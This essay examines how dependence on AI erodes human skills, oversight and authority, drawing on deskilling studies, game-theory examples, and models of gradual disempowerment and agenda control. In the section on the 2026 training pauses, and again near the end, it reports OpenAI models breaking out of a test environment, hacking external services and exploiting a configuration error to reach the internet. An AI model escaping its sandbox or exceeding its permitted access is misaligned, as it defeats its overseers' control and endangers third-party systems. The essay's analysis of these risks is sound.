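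People can also stop needing a skill. Few photographers today can develop film, but they can still recognise a bad photograph, so they have lost little. Losing a skill matters more when people still need it to judge the machine's work, to manage when the machine fails or to learn something else. For example, a doctor who can no longer read X-rays cannot check a machine's reading against the image.

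The best-known evidence that experienced doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths called adenomas, some of which become cancers. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared the doctors' colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

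The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so something else that changed between the two periods may have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season, the mix of patients and longer trends as possible explanations. The review's search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no clear sign that doctors lost skill or learned from using an AI system. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the system, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of procedures before, 26.7 percent with the system and 27.2 percent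 afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the system, and then to 36.3 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before.

The trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and they may have improved over the months for reasons unrelated to AI. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the system than without it, perhaps because they paid it little attention. If so, they had no chance to become dependent on it.

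The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI with some patients when they were studied working without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the system is gone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when an AI system was running, which looks more like a change of habit than lost knowledge. The old habit may return within weeks. But if the system breaks down on an ordinary working day, doctors will be in the same position as the Polish ones, and skills that return later will not help that day's patients.

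Airline pilots have relied on automation for years. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots were rusty at scanning the instruments and flying by hand, but these skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation flew seemed to retain these latter skills better. The researchers had no record of how well the pilots performed before they relied on automation, so they could not measure the decline directly.

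### Whether beginners learn

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when a machine does the exercise for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without help, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which programmers need to do when they review what an AI tool has written. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster.

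Shen and Tamkin tested people soon after a single short session. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, count that study among those with small samples. They recruited 1,222 people for their own three experiments, which took about 15 minutes each. Participants solved a series of problems, and some had help from the chatbot GPT-5, which would give the answer to anyone who asked. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

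In the first experiment, which used fraction problems, people who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of the problems and skipped 20 percent after it was taken away, while people who had never had it solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with the chatbot could meet that threshold by copying its answers, so more weak participants may have remained in the chatbot group.

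The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, 71 percent against 77, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the chatbot answered 76 percent of the questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, compared with 89 percent and 1 percent for the rest.

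Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to add fractions. The people without a chatbot had just worked through about a dozen problems alone, so they were better practiced, while the others had lost a helper without warning. The experiments therefore show the first step of the loop, in which help reduces practice, more clearly than they show lost ability. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by giving up. The researchers tested them immediately and cannot say whether the effect lasted even until the next day.

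Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people gave up, though their experiments tested neither. People who have just watched a machine finish a task in seconds may find it unreasonably slow to do the same task alone. They may also never learn what they can manage by themselves, because they have not had to try. Either would weaken their confidence even if their ability stayed the same, so they would defer to the machine more than their skill warranted.

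### When the loop fails

People often reject machines that are better than they are. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants chose whether to earn money from their own forecasts or from a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat people. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports that 75 percent of studies on algorithmic advice find such aversion and that it is strongest among experts.

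Other experiments show the opposite. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

These results are compatible with those of Shaw and Nave. An expert who already has an answer, and has seen the machine make mistakes, has grounds to question its advice. Those grounds are missing when someone is stuck on an unfamiliar puzzle, receives a fluent answer and never learns whether it was right. Experts who distrust machines will keep practising, which slows the loop, but they will also overrule machines that are right and harm their patients or clients as a result. Their distrust gives little protection to beginners, who trained with the machine from the start.

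The kind of help people get also matters a great deal. In the second fractions experiment, 61 percent of people with the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers, and when they later worked without it, they solved 65 percent of the problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who had never had the chatbot. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who said they had ignored it solved 89 percent, more than people who had never had it. Part of the difference therefore probably reflects the kind of person who asks for answers.

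Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned different kinds of help to nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better in practice than students with no AI, but scored 17 percent lower in a later exam taken without it. Other students had a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. They did far better in practice than students with no AI, but about the same in the exam.

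Other AI tutors have helped students learn. In a 2025 experiment led by Greg Kestin at Harvard, 194 physics students learned more from an AI tutor that took them through problems one step at a time than from a well-taught class on the same material. The experiment covered only two lessons.

Evidence from the board game Go covers a much longer period. Programs overtook the best human players in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950 and found that the quality of their decisions rose markedly after the programs took the lead. Some of the gain may come from memorised openings, but players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. Players study with programs but have to play without them, because tournament rules forbid consulting one during a game. Doctors get no such practice at working unaided if their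 hospital leaves the program on for every patient.

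## Why competition and missing alternatives make it hard to stop

A hospital that uses a program to read every X-ray may eventually employ nobody who can read one without it. The managers would then find it hard to switch the program off, even though no law prevents it and they may have good evidence that the program has become unsafe. Patients with broken bones would wait for weeks, and those who could travel would go to the hospital in the next town.

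Competition can make it hard for an organisation to rely less on a machine, even while its staff are still fully skilled. An organisation with no rivals, such as a tax office, can also find it hard if it has no other way to do the work.

### Two firms that drop human review

Suppose two online lenders use AI to decide on loans, and each pays people to check the decisions. Each lender earns 10 million a year (the numbers are invented). A lender that stops checking saves 2 million in wages but loses 5 million on bad loans that a reviewer would have caught. It can also answer applicants in minutes instead of days, which wins it 6 million in profit from a rival that still checks. If both stop, neither is faster, so neither gains business from the other.

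These are their annual profits in millions:

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps review | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 13 |
| A drops review | A 13, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

A earns 3 million more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and earn 7 million each, although they would have earned 10 million each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither manager is careless or trusts the machine too much, because a manager who understands the whole table will still drop review.

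Dropping review is profitable if the wages saved plus the business at stake (2 million + 6 million) exceed the cost of the extra mistakes (5 million). If a regulator fined lenders enough to raise the cost of the extra mistakes above 8 million, both would keep their reviewers. They might also keep them if customers preferred a lender whose staff checked its decisions. If the reviewers catch no mistakes, or overrule a machine that is usually right, competition only removes a useless expense.

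The table leaves out the borrowers. Suppose the mistakes mostly harm people the system wrongly refuses, and cost each lender only 1 million. Each lender then earns 11 million when both drop review, so neither has reason to regret the change or ask for a rule against it.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a similar choice facing a hammer factory owner who doesn't want to lay off workers she has known for years. A competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so she must either buy robots too or close. The robots in this story never make mistakes, which removes the main reason a real firm would hesitate. AI companies are under similar pressure. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the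 technology's risks more acute.

### What it costs to switch off

An organisation without a fallback loses output from the day it switches the machine off until people can do the work again. Switching off pays only if the expected harm of continuing is greater than the output lost in the meantime:

p × D > V × T × (1 − f) / 2

Here p is the chance that the machine will cause a serious accident if it stays on, and D is the cost of that accident. V is the value of a month's work, f is the share of the work that the remaining staff can do on the first day, and T is the number of months until they can do all of it. The loss is divided by two because the staff improve steadily over that time.

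Suppose a group of hospitals uses a program to read scans, and this work is worth 10 million a month. Engineers find a fault that has a 10 percent chance of causing 200 million worth of harm at some point in the next five years, so the expected harm is 20 million. These invented figures show how the cost of stopping could change as the fallback decays:

| Years since adoption | Work staff could do on the first day | Months to rebuild | Output lost | Chance of an accident above which stopping pays |
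| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 4 million | 2% |
| 5 | 40% | 12 | 36 million | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 30 | 135 million | 68% |

The hospitals should switch the program off if they discover the fault after one year, but not after five or ten. The program and the fault are the same in every row, and only the fallback differs. After ten years, keeping the program running would make sense even if an accident were more likely than not. Kaczynski's comparison of turning off the machines to suicide describes the extreme case, in which people can do none of the work and need its output to stay alive.

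The calculation assumes that trained staff would eventually do the work as well as the program. If they never could, the work would be permanently worse at hospitals that stopped using the program. Each improvement in the program therefore increases how much the hospitals would lose by stopping, even if nobody loses any skill.

It also assumes that the hospitals switch the program off before training people. After five years, they would do better to train people while it is still running. Suppose training takes a year and costs 5 million, and the accident is equally likely to happen in any of the five years. The expected harm during the training year is then 4 million, so this gradual exit costs 9 million in total, compared with 36 million for stopping at once and 20 million in expected harm for never stopping.

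Phasing out a machine gradually does not work if a fault in it could cause an accident within weeks. Hospitals that keep staff as a fallback must also pay for people they do not yet need, while a rival with no fallback can charge less. Competition therefore encourages organisations to let their fallback decay long before they have any reason to stop using the machine.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar process in government, called a "capacity cascade". Each crisis takes analysts away from long-term work, until it would cost too much to rebuild their expertise in competition with the machines. In the simulation, governments reach this point after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if they adopt safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These figures come from equations rather than observations of any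 government, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of its speed.

### When institutions stop needing people

In Butler's letter, people and machines depended on each other. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this dependence could become one-sided. People would go on needing the economy and the state, but with AI to do the work, the economy and the state would no longer need people. The argument consists of six claims:

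1. Economies, states and other large systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
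4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make others worse. For example, a company can use its wealth to obtain laws that make it wealthier.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

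Implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has to exercise it deliberately. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers, who may refuse to shoot their neighbours. Labour receives about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it, so most firms need people both as workers and as customers. Harmful ideologies have also had a limit, because a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Machines that could fight, work and spread ideas would weaken all these limits, even if people's legal rights stayed the same.

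Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to adopt AI because it can make faster decisions and because copying a program is much easier than training a person. Employers also face many rules and taxes when they employ people, but few when they use AI. Governments have rivals abroad, want cheaper administration, and may prefer systems that do not disobey. Individuals may turn to AI for patience and affection that they can't easily get from other people. Once most people around them use it, they may find it hard to take part in social life without it.

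People may also stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over, so the human fallback can disappear before the machines are good enough to replace it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Hospitals kept training them and still need them. If hospitals had stopped, they would now have a shortage of radiologists and a much stronger reason to depend on whatever programs they could buy.

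The outcome could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay prosperous but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while the share of spending that people control falls from all of it to a tenth. People would be twice as rich but have no say over the other nine-tenths. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford basic necessities in an economy that looks wealthy.

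Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem elsewhere, because people would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

The third claim is the hardest to assess. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, although most no longer work and none fight, partly because pensioners vote. Explicit influence, such as voting, can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners have working relatives, and ending elections would still require human soldiers and officials to enforce it. No society has yet tested whether votes would be enough to protect people if almost nobody's work were needed.

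Even very extensive delegation can be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep effective rights to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if people lose every realistic way to reverse it, and showing that they have requires evidence beyond the delegation itself.

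### Slower decisions in war

Armies have a much stronger incentive than companies to keep up with their rivals, because an army that decides too slowly may lose a battle rather than customers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to armed forces. They expect commanders to conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper, and they note that failing to adopt it "may appear irresponsible". If an officer needs two minutes to approve a response to an attack and the enemy's machine needs two seconds, the officer's own side will be tempted to remove him from the decision, and no regulator has authority over both countries to forbid it.

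Human judgment can prevent a disaster even when it is slower than a machine's. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, but he declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. A machine that followed the procedure would have reported an attack, though his superiors might also have doubted it.

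A lender may profit when its rival makes bad loans, but a nuclear power is in danger from its enemy's mistakes as well as its own. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. The United States and China took a small step in this direction in November 2024, when their presidents affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

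Such a promise is much harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons it emitted. Inspectors have no comparable way to tell whether an officer really considers a machine's recommendation or just confirms it.

### Resistance and slow adoption

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how one loss of influence leads to another, but he thinks they neglect the human reactions that could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers, for example, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict between groups that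 live off AI and groups that lose from it. He also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths.

History supports Jedlička's view that people will resist, but gives less reason to think they will win. The British government sent soldiers against the textile workers and made breaking their employers' machines punishable by death. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a 148-day strike, but the studios still needed them to write scripts. If machines could write the scripts, a strike would cost the studios much less. Workers' resistance is most effective while employers still depend on them. Jedlička accepts that a gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and by then people might have less power to refuse. Voters are in a different position from strikers because they can pass a law even if nobody needs their labour, as long as the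 state still obeys it.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute how quickly this could happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to keep AI under control because unreliable systems are bad for business, and they expect supervising AI to become a large part of people's work. In the lenders' example, a firm would then lose more from mistakes than it gained from speed.

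The market for self-driving taxis offers some evidence that competition punishes companies whose machines cause harm. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis a year later, while Waymo, a rival company, kept expanding. But the injury was obvious and a regulator had the power to act, whereas usually nobody finds out when a lender wrongly refuses a loan.

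Most EU firms had little AI to depend on as recently as 2025. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI that year. The share was 55 percent among large firms, and it ranged by country from 5 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, which fits Jedlička's expectation of different paths. But the overall share had risen by almost half in a year, from 13.5 percent in 2024. The survey also counts a firm that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that has handed over its credit decisions, so it doesn't measure how many firms would struggle to stop using AI.

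### What the training pauses of 2026 tested

OpenAI was one of two leading AI companies that interrupted their own work in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Smaller-scale training and work on products for customers continued during the two-week pause, but OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered.

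In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

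Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next major model, although it had not had a new incident. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that training would begin in January rather than November so that the company could improve its security and make the model behave more reliably as intended. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

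Each company paused without waiting for its rivals, so competition does not rule out every pause. But these pauses were short, and a company can accept a delay of a few weeks more easily than one of a year. A report summarised by Fudan University warns that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making AI much safer, and proposes that laboratories in several countries pause together. Amodei wants laws that would bind every company, but he also called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

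Outsiders also have trouble checking a voluntary pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that only Anthropic knew the original starting date and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready. The post also says that the company had told investors about a delay in October and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

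The two companies delayed models that nobody outside them relied on yet, so their customers lost almost no output. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic's existing models remained available. The pauses therefore show that developers can halt their own work, but not that users could do without a system they already depend on.

OpenAI's own researchers, who use its models in their work, came closer to testing that. The September pause covered internal use of the most advanced models as well as training, and the company managed without them for 11 days. But it employs highly skilled programmers, who could presumably still use older models and had good reason to expect the newer ones back.

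An accident in July 2024 shows how a sudden stop can harm ordinary users, although AI did not cause it. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but hospitals had to postpone operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta recovered more slowly than other airlines, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes and its staff could not assign crews by hand quickly enough.

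## How dependence turns into power, and who holds it

In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted hospitals and airlines that depended heavily on the company. CrowdStrike did not use that dependence to get anything from them, but it could have threatened to withdraw its software unless they paid more. Such a threat is more likely to work when customers badly need the software and can't get something similar elsewhere.

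### Need and alternatives

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed a general theory of power in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants something A controls and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the burden of switching. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. A can therefore have power without using it, and others will see it only when A demands something B does not want to do.

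If a town's builders can borrow from only one bank, they have to accept its terms unless those terms are so bad that they would rather not build. If a second bank opens, the first loses power over them even though it is as rich as before. Emerson concluded that power is a property of a relationship, and that calling someone powerful means little unless one also says over whom.

Dependence is usually mutual. Suppose a hospital buys a program to read its scans. The supplier has the advantage if it has a thousand other customers, but if the hospital provides half of its revenue, each can ruin the other. Emerson pointed out that when dependence is balanced in this way, both sides still have a great deal of power over each other.

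According to his theory, the hospital could reduce the supplier's advantage in four ways. It could learn to want the program less, find another supplier, or make the current supplier value its business more. It could also bargain jointly with other hospitals, as workers do when they form a union, so that the supplier could not sell to those hospitals instead.

People may also change their values until the other side's demands hurt less, which leaves the imbalance as it was. Emerson called this cost reduction and suggested that it might explain how members of low castes lose their freedom painlessly. The treatise in *Erewhon* similarly predicts that people's desires will never openly clash with those of the machines. People who adjust this way may be content, but they have no more alternatives than before and are just as exposed to the next demand.

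Emerson's rule is closer to a definition than to a tested law. He gave no units for power or dependence, and left later research to find out exactly how need and alternatives combine. But the rule explains why needing a machine is not enough to put someone in its owner's power. The driver with the navigation app needs some app, but if she can install a rival in a minute, the company behind hers can demand very little of her.

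### Rulers and their experts

People can also depend on others for knowledge. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, that a political master facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or a whole people. A minister who wants to abolish a tax has to ask her officials what would happen, and they can choose which difficulties to mention. Weber added that officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

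But he denied that being indispensable is enough to give anyone power. If it were, he argued, slaves would have held power wherever the economy ran on their labour. Emerson's rule suggests why they did not. Masters needed slaves as a group but could replace any one of them, and used force to stop them from acting together. Slaves also depended on their masters for food and their lives. Senior officials are harder to replace, and their master often cannot tell when they are misleading her.

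Weber described one defence, in which a ruler puts the same question to several experts and uses each to check the others. A minister who consults three AI systems gets this protection only if the systems have different interests and make different mistakes.

### How a principal loses real authority

Two economists turned Weber's observation into a mathematical model. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe a principal, who has the formal authority to choose a project, and an agent who looks for projects on her behalf. Each of them learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The principal becomes informed with probability E and the agent with probability e, which leaves three possible outcomes:

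- With probability E, the principal is informed and chooses the project she likes best.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed. He proposes the project he likes best, and she accepts it because she might do worse by choosing for herself.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a hospital director decides which wards to expand. She used to study the question herself and take proposals from a planning official, but now she relies on a program that is almost always informed:

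| | E | e | Director chooses | Agent chooses | Nothing happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the official | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| With the program | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

She still signs every decision and can reject any proposal, yet the program in effect makes 94 percent of the choices.

In the model, a sensible director would also do less of her own research with the program than with the official, because she gains less from it. If her favourite project is worth B to her, the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Becoming informed is then worth (1 − αe)B more to her than staying uninformed. If α is 0.9, that gain is 0.37B with the official but only 0.11B with the program, less than a third as much. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates gain real authority when their superior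 is overloaded or has to decide quickly.

Whether she is worse off depends on α. Ignoring the cost of her research, her expected benefit is (E + (1 − E)eα)B. If α is 0.9, this rises from 85 percent of B with the official to 90 percent with the program, so she gains by giving up almost all of her real authority. If α is 0.5, it falls from 74 percent to 52 percent. She does equally well under both arrangements when α is about 0.83. In the model's terms, then, dependence is harmless only if the machine's proposals serve people's interests closely enough.

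Aghion and Tirole assume that α is always above zero, so the agent's favourite project does the principal at least some good, and accepting it blindly is better than doing nothing. If some proposals could harm her, she would have reason to refuse any that the agent could not show to be safe. Aghion and Tirole note that she could use her formal authority to demand evidence of safety. But if the program is opaque, she may not be able to check that evidence.

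In the model, a human agent who expects his boss to overrule him makes less effort, which gives her a reason to interfere less. This does not apply to a program, so the director can check its proposals as often as she is able to without discouraging it.

The program's supplier, however, may behave much like a human agent. In the model, a subordinate gains from helping his boss become better informed only if β, the share of his best possible benefit that he gets from her favourite project, is greater than e. Since e is 0.99 for the program, a supplier that profits from the program's recommendations would almost never want the director to understand the choice better.

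### Counting the people who can decide

Most public decisions involve more than one principal. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to track who can settle them. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux, who work at the American research organisation RAND, propose three measurements: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

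Suppose three doctors choose a hospital's new equipment by majority vote. Any two of them can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions, each with two human members. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce people's influence:

- **Disenfranchisement** removes people from the decision. If the hospital leaves the choice to one doctor and a program that prepares the paperwork, the minimal coalition shrinks to one person.
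- **Enfranchisement** gives AI systems a share in it. If a program takes one doctor's seat, only one of the three minimal coalitions is still all human. If two copies of the program have seats and always vote alike, the remaining doctor can never change the result.
- **Agenda control** leaves all the votes with people but lets a program shape what they vote on.

Agenda control can be decisive even when every option gets a hearing. Suppose the doctors rank a scanner, an ambulance and a laboratory as follows:

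| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor 1 | Scanner | Ambulance | Laboratory |
| Doctor 2 | Ambulance | Laboratory | Scanner |
| Doctor 3 | Laboratory | Scanner | Ambulance |

Three doctors are voting on whether their hospital should buy a scanner, an ambulance or a laboratory. Two of them prefer the scanner to the ambulance, two prefer the ambulance to the laboratory, and two prefer the laboratory to the scanner. A program schedules a vote between two of the options, then a vote between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between the ambulance and the laboratory, the ambulance wins and then loses to the scanner. If the first vote is between the scanner and the laboratory, the hospital ends up with the ambulance, and if it is between the scanner and the ambulance, the hospital ends up with the laboratory. If the doctors vote for what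 they prefer each time, the program determines what the hospital buys by setting the order of the votes, even though any two doctors can still win any vote.

People may notice an odd order of votes but are less likely to notice a missing option, as Boudreaux explains in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). If a program sorts through 200 possible purchases and shows the doctors three, they will not know what else they could have chosen.

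In the model, the erosion ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse this: the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions at once would be disruptive. The danger depends on how small the coalition is and who belongs to it. A jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, but it includes every juror.

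Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A falling override rate is hard to interpret because people may have stopped checking, or the AI may have improved enough to justify fewer overrides. Telling these apart requires measuring how often people accept answers that later prove wrong.

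No known study has tracked these measurements in a real government or company over several years. In June 2026 RAND was still developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making. Auditors would also have to decide whom to count as a decision-maker. The official who signs 2,000 benefit decisions a day formally belongs to a decisive coalition, but she rarely knows enough about a decision to have real authority over it. Sienicki and Sienicki place human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as conceptual shorthand.

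### Whether a machine can hold power

Emerson wrote about people and groups, which want things from one another. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence, argued in a 1960 reply to Wiener in *Science* that a machine has no will. Unless it malfunctions, he thought, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, and any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He allowed that machines might one day change their own rules or design better machines, but only after someone had instructed them how to proceed.

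Samuel was right that losing to a machine does not put anyone in its power. He could stop playing checkers whenever he liked, and his program was doing what he wanted by playing well.

But his argument does not answer Wiener's worry that criticism may come too late. People can lose control of a machine that has no desire to take it, as a driver does when she falls asleep. In Edge's *A Crisis of Control*, the writer Nicholas Carr describes how the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a new program with a hidden bug on 1 August 2012. The firm's programmers took 45 minutes to diagnose and fix the problem, and by then the program had made more than four million deals and nearly bankrupted the firm. Knight lost control of its money during that time, but neither the program nor the people who wrote it gained any power.

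*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even a machine that does what its users intend could leave them with less control. If the machine isn't designed to avoid reducing people's options, many small acts of help may gradually reduce them, as the navigation app did for the driver.

Samuel allowed for a possible exception in networks of artificial neurons trained by reward and punishment, which he wrote might behave unpredictably because nobody would know their internal connections. He did not consider them a threat, since the largest in his day were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, but he thought people would need to look much more closely if practical ones were ever built. Today's general-purpose AI systems are networks of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, which nobody at the company had told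 them to do. This shows that Samuel's assurance about instructions no longer holds, though it does not show that the models have a will in his sense.

If Samuel was right that machines have no will of their own, the hospital director who follows the program is still following the people who built it. Its proposals reflect their choices, such as which outcomes to reward. Carr agrees with Samuel that machines will go on doing their programmers' bidding, but he points out that how these systems work and the intentions behind them are hidden from the people who depend on them. He says this creates "an imbalance of power".

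### OpenAI and Cursor

Companies that own AI models can refuse to supply them. In August 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and AI company controlled by Elon Musk, completed its purchase of Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code with a choice of AI models. Two weeks later OpenAI announced it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other Musk companies had broken them. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice allowed but said it would not provide any new models during the notice period. OpenAI was also dealing with a competitor, since SpaceX sells its own AI models, and Musk had recently lost a lawsuit against OpenAI.

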